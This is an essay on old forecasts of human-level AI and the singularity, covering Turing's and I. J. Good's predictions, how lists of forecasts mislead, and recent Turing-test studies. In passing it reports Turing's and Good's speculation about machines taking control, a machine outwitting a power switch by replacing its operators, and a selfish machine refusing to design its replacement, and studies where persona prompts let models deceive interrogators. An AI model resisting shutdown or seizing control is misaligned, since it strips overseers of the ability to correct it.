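# Predictions of Human-Level AI or a Singularity by 2000, and How Lists of Past Forecasts Mislead

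## The claim that AI was due by 2000, and how to check an old forecast

Since the early years of electronic computing, researchers and writers have predicted when human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive. Some of the dates they gave fell at or near 2000. Other forecasts concerned a technological singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unpredictable. Neither had happened by the end of 2000, and people who doubt newer forecasts often cite the old ones as a reason. In the usual telling, believers expected the event in 2000, postponed it when it failed to happen, and have kept postponing it since. Whether that account is fair depends on who made each forecast and exactly what they said.

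### The exchange of November 2010

*The Curve of Capability*, an essay by a developer posting as rwallace, argued that each doubling of computing power or effort buys about the same gain in capability, so machines that help to design better machines would produce steady exponential growth and no sudden leap. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write a great deal about AI. Commenters argued over whether either side's theory could ever fail a test, and rwallace lost patience, writing, "Did you know the Singularity was supposed to happen in 2000?" According to rwallace, the date then moved to 2005 and later to 2010, and no believer had ever taken the misses as evidence against the theory. In November 2010 somebody asked for evidence that these predictions had been made.

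Another commenter, vaguely aware of claims for 2010, asked for citations for 2000 and 2005. Having none to hand, rwallace offered from memory "a number of people predicting 2000" and thought that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, was one of the earliest. The reply was that Turing had never discussed anything much like a singularity, and had expected in 1950 that machines would take around fifty years to pass his conversational test. (This is a loose summary, as Turing forecast a particular rate of success in five minutes of questioning.) Conceding the point about the singularity, rwallace maintained that Turing had predicted human-level AI by 2000 and that some later people had predicted a singularity. But rwallace had found no citations for these later predictions in a quick search, and gave that as one reason for not writing a post on failed singularity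 predictions.

The next commenter, apparently a different person, hoped there was also another reason, that forecasts had always covered a wide range of dates, so anyone could prove a point by choosing which to highlight. Looking at all of them would not solve the problem, because people tend to state and then repeat the more extreme forecasts.

One reply in the thread did name people, citing a list by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. None of the dates it cited was 2000: the list had 2001 for Nick Hogard, 2004 for Nick Bostrom and 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reply also described the entries as poorly referenced.

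The participants also argued about what such a history would prove if it were accurate. One thought that, if rwallace was right about the history, repeated failure without any change of mind ought to disturb anyone who revises beliefs in response to evidence. Another had learned from failed predictions to distrust predictors, which is different from doubting the event. A third joked that nuclear fusion is always 25 years away, and so is the decay of an atom of promethium-145. The physics is correct, since that isotope has a half-life of about 17.7 years, which gives an average life of 17.7 / ln 2, or roughly 25 years. The atom's chance of decaying in the coming year never changes, so as long as it hasn't decayed, the expected wait is still 25 years. Similarly, someone who thinks that AI depends on one unpredictable discovery could keep naming a date 25 years away without being inconsistent.

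The answer to the joke was also good. Physicists expect this of the atom, but there would be cause for worry if they had announced a fixed time for a sample to decay and kept postponing it without changing their hypotheses. So the charge of moving the date holds only if the same people, or at least the same theory, produced each successive date. If three different writers predicted 2000, 2005 and 2010, none of them postponed anything.

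Most versions of the complaint are less specific. An anonymous reader commenting on *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (2010), a story about experts' expectations on the technology news site Slashdot, wrote only, "I think we heard these exact same words 50 years ago," without saying whose words they were. The argument persists in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (a near-synonym for human-level AI), which includes among its reasons that some well-known people now making aggressive forecasts have made wrong ones before. This claim is narrower than rwallace's and easier to test because it concerns the records of particular people.

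### Four terms and the forecasts that go with them

Much of the confusion in the 2010 exchange came from treating human-level AI and the singularity as one event. Two other concepts fall between them. An ultraintelligent machine is British statistician I. J. Good's term for a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* recounts that Good pointed out in 1965 that a capable enough machine could improve itself. The runaway improvement that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. In *New report*, Eliezer Yudkowsky summarizes Good's thesis as a sufficiently advanced machine building a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one again, and so on until it vastly exceeds human intelligence.

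"Singularity" has the least fixed meaning of the four terms, so two people who both write "the singularity by 2040" may be forecasting different things. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, and a primer reposted in *A futurist post* (2010) credits his 1993 essay with popularising the idea. The same primer defines the singularity, without mentioning machine intelligence, as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not comprehend its rules and technologies. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a hostile account, describes the idea as exponential technological growth taken to its logical conclusion, with robots swimming in the bloodstream alongside the superintelligent organisms.

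Human-level AI does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. When the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an explosion was likely, he relied on the further premise that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Summary*, a digest of David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, reports that Chalmers gave only a brief defense of the premise, and that machine intelligence appears to have grown more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Someone who agrees with Thorstad can still expect human-level AI soon, so recording that expectation as a singularity forecast may attribute to the forecaster a belief they reject.

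The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have different dates for brain-scale hardware, a conversational test and the singularity, a transformation of human life. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) explained that a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain was about twenty years off (around 2025), and that Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045. *The Long Bet* (bascule, 2009) opened a science forum discussion of Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Anyone who mistook the hardware date for the singularity date would judge the forecast wrong twenty years too early.

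### Five checks

An old forecast is usable as evidence once a reader can answer five questions about it.

1. What are the exact words in the original? Paraphrases drift, and later writers copy the paraphrase. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text about the singularity, objected that the draft put the phrase "event horizon" in quotation marks as Vinge's, although the 1993 article mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. Wikipedia did credit Vinge with a remark about black holes, the commenter noted, but its citation led to a page by the Singularity Institute, an organisation that promoted the subject, and not to Vinge. Memory can also delete a forecast. A speaker on Big Think had seen no place where Turing ever made a prediction about the Turing test, yet the passage that *Turing's intelligent machines* (2012) reproduces contains the words "I believe that in about fifty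 years' time".

2. What date do the words imply? Often the forecaster gives an interval, and the reader has to add it to the year of writing, which may be earlier than the year of the edition on the shelf. Arguments in several steps are harder. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post by Anders Sandberg about a talk with Carl Shulman, sets out a "hardware argument" that some singularity writers use: cheap processors of human-level power by, for instance, 2040; human-level AI within thirty years of that; then an intelligence explosion. The only year in those steps is 2040, but the latest date they allow for human-level AI is 2070.

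3. What event does the forecast describe? In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that a model which seems like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. A later statement gave 2026 or 2027 for AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On a list with a single column headed "AGI", this looks like a date slipping by about a year. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, where both passages appear, makes the obvious point that they are different ideas and could reasonably have different timelines.

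4. How confident was the forecaster? Amodei's second statement carries two levels of confidence in one sentence, "possibly" for 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" for no later than 2030. Missing the earlier date would count only mildly against such a forecast, and missing the later one would count heavily. A list that keeps only the year 2027 throws this away. It treats a guess, a best estimate and an outer limit alike.

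5. Did the forecaster attach a condition? "If funding continues, then by 1990" is wrong only if the funding continued and the event still failed to occur. If the money stopped, nobody ever tested the forecast. It may have been a poor one all the same, since the forecaster may have had no good reason to expect the money, but the passing of 1990 does not settle that.

A disputed case from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) involves most of these at once. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010. Commenters traced the attribution to a sentence about hardware that begins "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century". On that condition, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach ten trillion operations a second, the speed he thought a humanlike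 computer needed, before 2010. Personal computers costing $1,000 would reach the same speed by 2030. The condition is about the pace of computer engineering, and the two dates are for when enough computing power would be available at each price. One critic read the surrounding text as putting the large effects of AI between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Another passed on a claim that the book gives 2028 for human-level AI. The choice of reading matters because a forecast of strong AI for 2010 has failed, while a forecast for 2028 still has two years to run at the end of 2026.

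### Two meanings of "verify"

Verifying a forecast can mean checking that the forecaster made it as quoted, or checking that it came true. Checking the quotation requires the original document and its date. To check whether the forecast came true, one has to know what happened and, much harder, have a standard for deciding whether what happened counts.

When a forecast supposedly failed, it is easy to confuse checking whether it came true with checking whether anyone made it. A reader told that the singularity was due in 2000 can quickly check that none occurred that year, and the claim then feels confirmed. But this doesn't show that anyone made the forecast, and Turing forecast something else. Invented or garbled predictions easily pass this kind of test because an extravagant event predicted for a date already past has almost certainly not happened.

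The opposite mistake is to reject a genuine forecast because it turned out wrong, or to doubt that a sensible person could have made it. An authentic forecast can be true, false, or still undecided, as Kurzweil's 2029 wager is. If the quotation is wrong, we can't use its outcome to assess the judgement of the person it is attributed to, though we may learn something from it about whoever passed it on.

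### How a forecast gets into the record

Checking forecasts one at a time cannot show whether a list resembles the forecasts people were making when its earliest entries appeared. That requires asking how each entry got onto the list. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when some forecasts are more likely than others to be included. According to the final comment in the 2010 exchange, it can arise when people decide whether to state a forecast and when others decide whether to repeat it.

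The first of those decisions separates volunteered forecasts, which people chose to publish in a book, speech or interview, from elicited forecasts, which people gave in response to a survey or study. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports a small survey that asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence when AI would reach four milestones: Turing-level intelligence, the intelligence of a third-grader, the ability to do Nobel-quality work, and superhuman intelligence. Fifteen of them expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. A significant share answered "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence, and people who think that seldom volunteer a forecast with a year in it. Asking does not remove selection altogether, because people who attend a conference on building general AI are more likely than most computer scientists to think it can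 be done.

The last quantity to record is the horizon, the number of years between when a forecast was made and the date it was made for. Turing's horizon in 1950 was about fifty years. Moravec's two hardware dates, counted from 1988, had horizons of about 22 and 42 years, so someone compiling a collection in 2011 could have marked the first as due but would have had to leave the second open. Nobody can work out a horizon for the dates 2000, 2005 and 2010 in rwallace's comment, because rwallace did not say who had set them or when.

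## Turing's forecast for the end of the century

The prediction that rwallace half remembered comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which Alan Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

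Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to the paper that this rate of error is the standard the machine has to reach, though Turing never put a figure on it. The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away.

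### The terms of the forecast

Later in the paper, Turing made a forecast with its own numerical standard. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers, with a storage capacity of about 10^9, to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, also treats these figures as a prediction separate from the pass mark.

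Turing did not derive the fifty years from anything. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and from this he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the programming "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion, close to the storage figure.) But he took the fifty years as given and worked out the number of people. He also thought this method too slow, and preferred to programme something like a child's mind and then teach it.

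Turing gave more of an argument for the storage figure. He measured capacity in binary digits, so 10^9 is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the computer at Manchester. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of that capacity was used to store visual impressions, so 10^9 should be enough, "at any rate against a blind man".

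An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so a flawless imitation would bring the 70% figure down to 50%. Turing was forecasting a machine that average people would still catch more than twice as often as they missed it in a five-minute conversation. Such a machine need not be able to do a job, learn a new subject or even keep up the pretence for an hour, so the forecast was for something far short of human-level AI. In the paper's last lines, Turing does hope for something like human-level AI, with machines that will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gives no date for it.

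Later writers have often omitted or misstated these details. Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), complains that people misquote Turing as having promised AI indistinguishable from human intelligence by the turn of the century, and that some reverse the figure, so that the machine fools the interrogator 70% of the time. Even careful authors shorten the forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes it roughly correctly in the introduction as a 30% pass rate by 2000, but inaccurately two pages later as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

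### The forecast about words

Turing also predicted in the same paragraph that, by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

This forecast is about people's language and opinions, so it could have come true with mediocre machines or failed with excellent ones. It is also hard to score. Turing had mocked the idea of settling whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, but testing this prediction would require a poll of educated people in 2000. Without one, there is only scattered evidence, such as a caption in *Alan Turing*, a BBC essay for his centenary in 2012, that still put "thinking machine" in quotation marks. A caption is weak evidence, but it suggests that the phrase had not become ordinary.

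### What he said on the radio

Turing discussed the subject again in three BBC programmes. The table compares what he said there with the statements he made in 1950, using the checks on date, event, confidence and conditions.

| Source | Event | Date given | Confidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 paper | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | "I believe"; offered as conjecture |
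| 1950 paper | Talk of machines thinking becomes uncontroversial | End of the century | "I believe" |
| 1950 paper | Machines compete with people in all purely intellectual fields | None | A hope |
| 1951 lecture | Machines outstrip human powers and take control | None | Assumes that thinking machines are possible |
| May 1951 talk | Typed answers extremely hard to tell from a man's | End of the century | "Probable"; only his opinion |
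| May 1951 talk | Machines supersede people | Within a thousand years | "Almost certainly", if it happens at all |
| January 1952 discussion | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | "I should say" |

The 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was broadcast on The '51 Society, a discussion programme. In it Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In the May talk Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments,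 humans as a species would feel greatly humbled.

The commenter who told rwallace that Turing had never discussed anything much like a singularity was mostly wrong. Turing did discuss machines quickly overtaking humanity, and in 1950 he wrote that a machine might soon modify its own programmes to achieve some purpose more effectively. But these passages don't describe an intelligence explosion or give a date anywhere near 2000, so they don't support the claim that he predicted a singularity for that year.

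Turing's May talk comes closer to predicting human-level AI by 2000 than his famous sentence of 1950 does. In the talk, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions in such a way that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man was answering. He had in mind something like an oral examination, but typed, and did not mention the paper's five-minute limit or 70% figure. The talk is therefore stronger evidence than the paper that Turing was overoptimistic. But it still describes only success at answering questions, and he did not specify how long the examination would last or how expert the examiner would be.

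Turing sounded much more cautious eight months later, in the discussion recorded on 10 January 1952. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites this answer to argue that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the beginning of this century. I don't think the answer is enough to establish that, because the May talk suggests the opposite.

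Copeland suggests that the 1952 forecast concerns a more substantial kind of success. That may be so, but the rules Turing described on air were not obviously stricter than those of his earlier game. The machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of a jury, who should not be experts on machines, and both versions allowed questions on almost any topic. Perhaps Turing had changed his mind or was thinking of much longer questioning. He probably did not misspeak, since Proudfoot reports that the speakers were reading from prepared remarks. The 1952 forecast is a reverse prediction, a statement that AI will not arrive by a given date, so any list that puts Turing under 2000 should also put him under "not before 2052".

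### The storage came and the programme did not

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. By 2000, the storage he had forecast was easy to find, since desktop computers commonly had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory and a hard disk of several gigabytes. The disk counts toward that storage because Turing included magnetic tracks when he calculated the Manchester machine's capacity.

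Turing's forecast about the programme can be compared with results from the Loebner Prize, the nearest thing to his experiment. This annual contest had offered $100,000 since 1991 for the first programme to pass a Turing test. Copeland reports that at the contest held at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook a human for a computer ten times but never mistook a computer for a human. The judges met one contestant at a time, and Copeland argues that this format is unfair to machines because judges determined not to be fooled call everyone a computer. They couldn't do that in Turing's three-player game, where the interrogator has to name one of the two contestants as human. Even so, no successes is far below Turing's 30%. Turing forecast only that a good enough programme would be possible, and a contest can't prove that nobody could have written one. But nobody had, so it is fair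 to count the forecast as a miss.

Nobody knows whether 10^9 binary digits would have been enough with the right programme. Llama 3.1, one of the models that have since done well, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, so even at one binary digit per parameter it would need about 400 times as much storage. A different method may need less.

### Tests with language models, 2024 to 2026

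Recent experiments come much closer to Turing's conditions. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked for five minutes with either a human or a program. They judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real humans 67% of the time. The same researchers then ran the three-player game in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, 284 participants each played eight five-minute rounds. In each round, the interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side on a split screen, then chose which one was human.

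The published figures mostly measure how often the machine won. They can be compared with Turing's 70% once they are converted into his measure, the chance of a correct identification.

| Test | Machine | Right identifications |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, 2024 | GPT-4 | 46% |
| One partner, 2024 | ELIZA | 78% |
| Three players | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 27% |
| Three players | Llama 3.1 with a persona | 44% |
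| Three players | ELIZA | 77% |
| Three players | GPT-4o | 79% |

(The one-partner figures include only conversations with the machine.) GPT-4.5 far exceeded the forecast. Interrogators should be right half the time if a machine imitates a human perfectly, but they were right only about a quarter of the time with GPT-4.5, so they were noticing some difference between the two players and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, no one had previously found models judged human as often as humans were in Turing's own format.

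GPT-4.5 did much better with a persona. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the prompt, which told the model to be a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge". With this prompt, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against people recruited online and 74 of 107 against students. Without it, the model won 32 of 76 and 18 of 65. That means the online interrogators identified the plain model correctly 58% of the time and the students 72%, so it meets Turing's forecast with the first group and just misses it with the second. Turing never explained who counts as an average interrogator. The study found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, so familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to make someone a better interrogator.

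Turing's rules allow a persona, since he permitted the machine "all sorts of tricks". But the winning tactic was to hide knowledge, which shows how little of a model's ability the game requires. Jones and Bergen had concluded from their earlier test that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence.

In the table, ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's own words back into questions, came within seven or eight points of the level Turing forecast for 2000. Some interrogators may have failed to recognise it because they were looking for a modern chatbot. But if such a simple program can get that close, reaching 70% is not a sign of human-level AI.

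Other experiments have also found that people identify their partners correctly less than 70% of the time. *Who are you?* describes an earlier online game with more than 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes and were right in 68% of games overall and 60% of games against bots. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges finished 36 games with 17 right answers, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small, but a rough 95% interval for the share of right answers, 32% to 63%, lies below 70%.

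Turing's 1950 forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. His 1952 forecast is harder to score because it involved a jury that could ask anything for as long as it liked, and five minutes with a volunteer is a poor substitute for that. If a machine passes that kind of test before 2052, it will have done so earlier than Turing predicted.

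## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good expected machines to supersede people within decades, whereas Turing had allowed a thousand years in his radio talk of May 1951. Good had been Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, as Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. He is the clearest case of a named author who forecast greater-than-human AI within the twentieth century, because he defined the machine, named the century and said in print how likely he thought it was. He also gave other dates, and between 1959 and 1970 he published four forecasts, each in a different form.

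### Four forecasts in eleven years

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989 counting from publication. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" at which it could start designing better ones, so his forecast was for a machine near that size.

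The guess applied only if somebody developed such a brain in the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose that he meant 60%, and that, if the condition was met, the date had a two-thirds chance of falling within his range and a one-sixth chance of falling on either side. (He gave none of these figures.) The chance of an artificial brain by 1989 would then be 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%, and the chance by the end of 2000 would be between 50% and 60%, which is a much less bold forecast than "in 20 years".

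The 1959 forecast can no longer come true. If somebody develops a really useful artificial brain between now and 2059, the range was wrong. If nobody does, the range was never tested, because it applied only if the brain was developed by then. Anyone who counts today's language models as such brains can already say the forecast missed by more than thirty years.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a single year, 1978, prefaced by "For what it is worth". He applied the date to "all this", which included an explosive development in science, mass unemployment and perhaps a summit conference at which the American and Russian machines decide to merge. Since 1978 is twenty years after the IBM lecture, this may be the same guess without its range. Good warned that he could be wrong and that machines might reach a ceiling where they were immensely useful for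 retrieving information but uninspired by gifted human standards. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Good made his famous forecast in the conclusions of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. He had finished the first draft in April 1963, so the forecast covered almost 38 years.

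This forecast gives a deadline but not a most likely year. Someone can consider 1978 the best guess and also think the machine will more probably than not exist by 2000, so the two statements don't show that Good postponed it by 22 years. The 1965 paper contains better evidence that he had given up on 1978. He expected the feats of people and computers working closely together "by say 1980" to attract large grants for further development, which makes little sense if he still expected the machine in 1978.

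The last of the four comes from Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, whose abstract gives the machine's arrival as "within a few decades". Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the originals of many early AI forecasts, quotes a more precise date from the paper, "c. 1994 ± 10", and says Good pushed his timelines back. The new date is later than 1978, but it does not push back the 1965 forecast, because a central date of 1994 still makes the machine more likely than not by 2000. Good also changed his date eight years before 1978, so rwallace's complaint about believers who ignore their failures does not fit him.

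| Published | Event | Date | Confidence and conditions | Position at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | A guess, if it happens within 100 years | Range missed, condition open |
| 1962 | An explosion in science and its social effects | 1978 | "For what it is worth" | Missed by at least 22 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, the last invention people need make | By the end of 2000 | "More probable than not" | Just missed its deadline |
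| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | "c.", with no probability for the range | Four years left |

How accurate Good looks depends on which row of this table a compiler uses. His 1962 guess was that human science would end in sixteen years, while his 1970 range had not run out when the century ended. SuperintelligenceRecord, a 2026 archive of failed predictions, uses only the 1965 statement and records its deadline as a predicted arrival in 2000.

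### The argument for an explosion

Good's dates usually appear alongside his five-step argument for an intelligence explosion, which Vernor Vinge and other writers on the singularity later took up.

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
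4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on.
5. Human intelligence is left far behind, and people need invent nothing more, provided that the first machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The mathematician John von Neumann described a precursor to the idea in lectures in 1949. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him on a critical size above which machines could produce others more complex than themselves.

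Step 4 is the weakest. A machine that designs better than any person may still be unable to improve much on itself, or each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which is why Chalmers needed his extra premise about proportionate gains. Good had considered a related objection in a note to his 1962 chapter, that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a human top-heavy. He also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

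B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

Good's argument does not predict when an ultraintelligent machine will be built. It assumes that one already exists, so its strength does not depend on whether the machine was built in 1978 or 2978. Good did expect the change to be abrupt once machines neared the critical size, with only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many. But that claim concerns the speed of change after the threshold and does not help predict when anyone will reach it. The failure of the 1965 forecast therefore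 does not refute the argument, and the argument by itself gives no reason to expect the machine by any particular year.

### What the dates rested on

In 1959, 1962 and 1965, Good gave reasons for thinking that the machine was feasible, but he did not calculate when it would arrive. In 1959 he weighed the vast number of neurons in the human cortex against the speed of electronics, which he thought might be a million times faster than neurons within ten years. Evolution had taken a very long time to produce a brain, but he argued that it was wasteful and blind, while engineers could select intelligently. These considerations are sensible, but they would fit a forecast of 60 years about as well as one of 20.

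Good's 1962 chapter treated evolutionary time as a rough guide to difficulty. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. This makes the last steps look easy, but the timing depends on how long the lizard-level machine would take to build, which he did not estimate.

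Good's estimates of the machine's cost varied widely. In his 1959 lecture, he supposed that a machine good enough to start the explosion would cost $100 million. In 1962 he guessed 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. By 1965 he put the cost of simulating every neuron at $100 billion, or ten dollars for each of ten billion neurons.

Good doubted that anyone would pay that much. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", while admitting that the value might be negative. He expected funders to provide no more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. That was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly a 360th of the price of the full simulation. He thought even this sum might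 be hard to raise without first building the machine. His 1965 forecast therefore relied on a much cheaper design or much cheaper parts, though he did not make it conditional on either.

Good's theory of meaning was partly an attempt to find a cheaper design for the machine. People tend to remember what a statement meant and forget its wording. Good assumed, as a pure guess, that every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways. A memory that stored each wording separately would then need 100 times as much room as one that stored meanings, and 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as many links to record which propositions go together. He concluded that brains represent meaning because it is economical, and that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do the same.

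To explain how a brain might do this, Good adapted a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a thought corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active for a while after the assembly has fired and influence which assembly fires next. On this view, the meaning of a statement to a listener lies in its effect on what the listener is likely to think afterwards. As a first approximation, he proposed this quantity for every assembly A:

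log [ P(A fires next, given the statement) / P(A fires next, given its negation) ]

Both probabilities are conditional on the same earlier thoughts and frame of mind. If the statement doesn't change what the listener thinks next, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

The theory made the project look shorter because programmers would not have to solve every problem of semantics before starting. Good believed that a large artificial neural network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does. But he expected a thorough quantitative theory to be difficult and the experiments to be laborious and expensive, and he did not say how many years either would take.

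Good's description of the machine was more accurate than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network that did many operations in parallel and had high linguistic ability. That is a fair description of a modern language model, except that he suggested connecting the neurons with tiny radio transmitters. He could be broadly right about the method and decades off on the timing because he had no measure of how much work it would take to build the machine.

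### Scoring a forecast of just over half

"More probable than not" covers any probability above 50%, so Good may have meant 51% or 95%. The forecast failed, and it was much worse if he meant 95%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A failed forecast of 51% scores 0.26, and one of 95% scores 0.90. An opponent who had given the machine a 49% chance would score 0.24, only slightly better than the forecaster at 51%, but a list of hits and misses would count the opponent as right and the forecaster as wrong.

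The failure of Good's forecast is some evidence that he was too optimistic. If he was well calibrated, events he thought 55% likely would happen 55% of the time, and the forecast had a 45% chance of failing. If he was so optimistic that such events would happen only 20% of the time, it had an 80% chance of failing. The failure therefore multiplies the odds that he was too optimistic by 80/45, or about 1.8. (Good called the logarithm of such a ratio the weight of evidence.) Someone who began undecided between the two hypotheses should end up about 64% confident that he was too optimistic. If he had said 90% instead of 55%, the ratio would have been 80/10, and the same person would end up 89% confident.

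Testing calibration properly takes many forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser wrote, was able to attempt this with forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed a hundred innovations as very likely in the last third of the twentieth century and apparently expected 90 to 95 of them by 2000, which turned out to be overconfident. Good's four forecasts cannot be used in this way because they all concern roughly the same event and would mostly fail together.

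A yes-or-no score also ignores the size of the miss. The 1965 forecast would have the same score if somebody had built an ultraintelligent machine in 2001. Nobody had come close by 2000, and this counts against Good more than the missed deadline itself. It counts most against the guess of 1978 and the range ending in 1989, which left much less room for error. Good was plainly too optimistic, but the sentence people usually quote to show this is the most cautious of his forecasts for the century.

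### What Good said later

By 1970 Good's argument no longer depended on his date being right. lukeprog quotes him as writing that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was worth considering because the repercussions, good or bad, would be enormous. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He warned that switching off the power might not work, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. In 1982 he was still writing about ultraintelligent machines, now as a possible way to solve the problems of philosophy.

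Good later changed his mind about the consequences. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Barrat reports that in it Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

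Barrat overstates things a little when he presents this as a U-turn by an optimist. Good had written in 1959 that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He later changed his mind about which to expect. He gave no new date in the passage Barrat quotes, though he wrote it only two years before the deadline he had set in 1965, and he still took it for granted that the machines were coming. When Virginia Tech, his old university, reissued his paper in 2005, the first sentence still had the word "survival".

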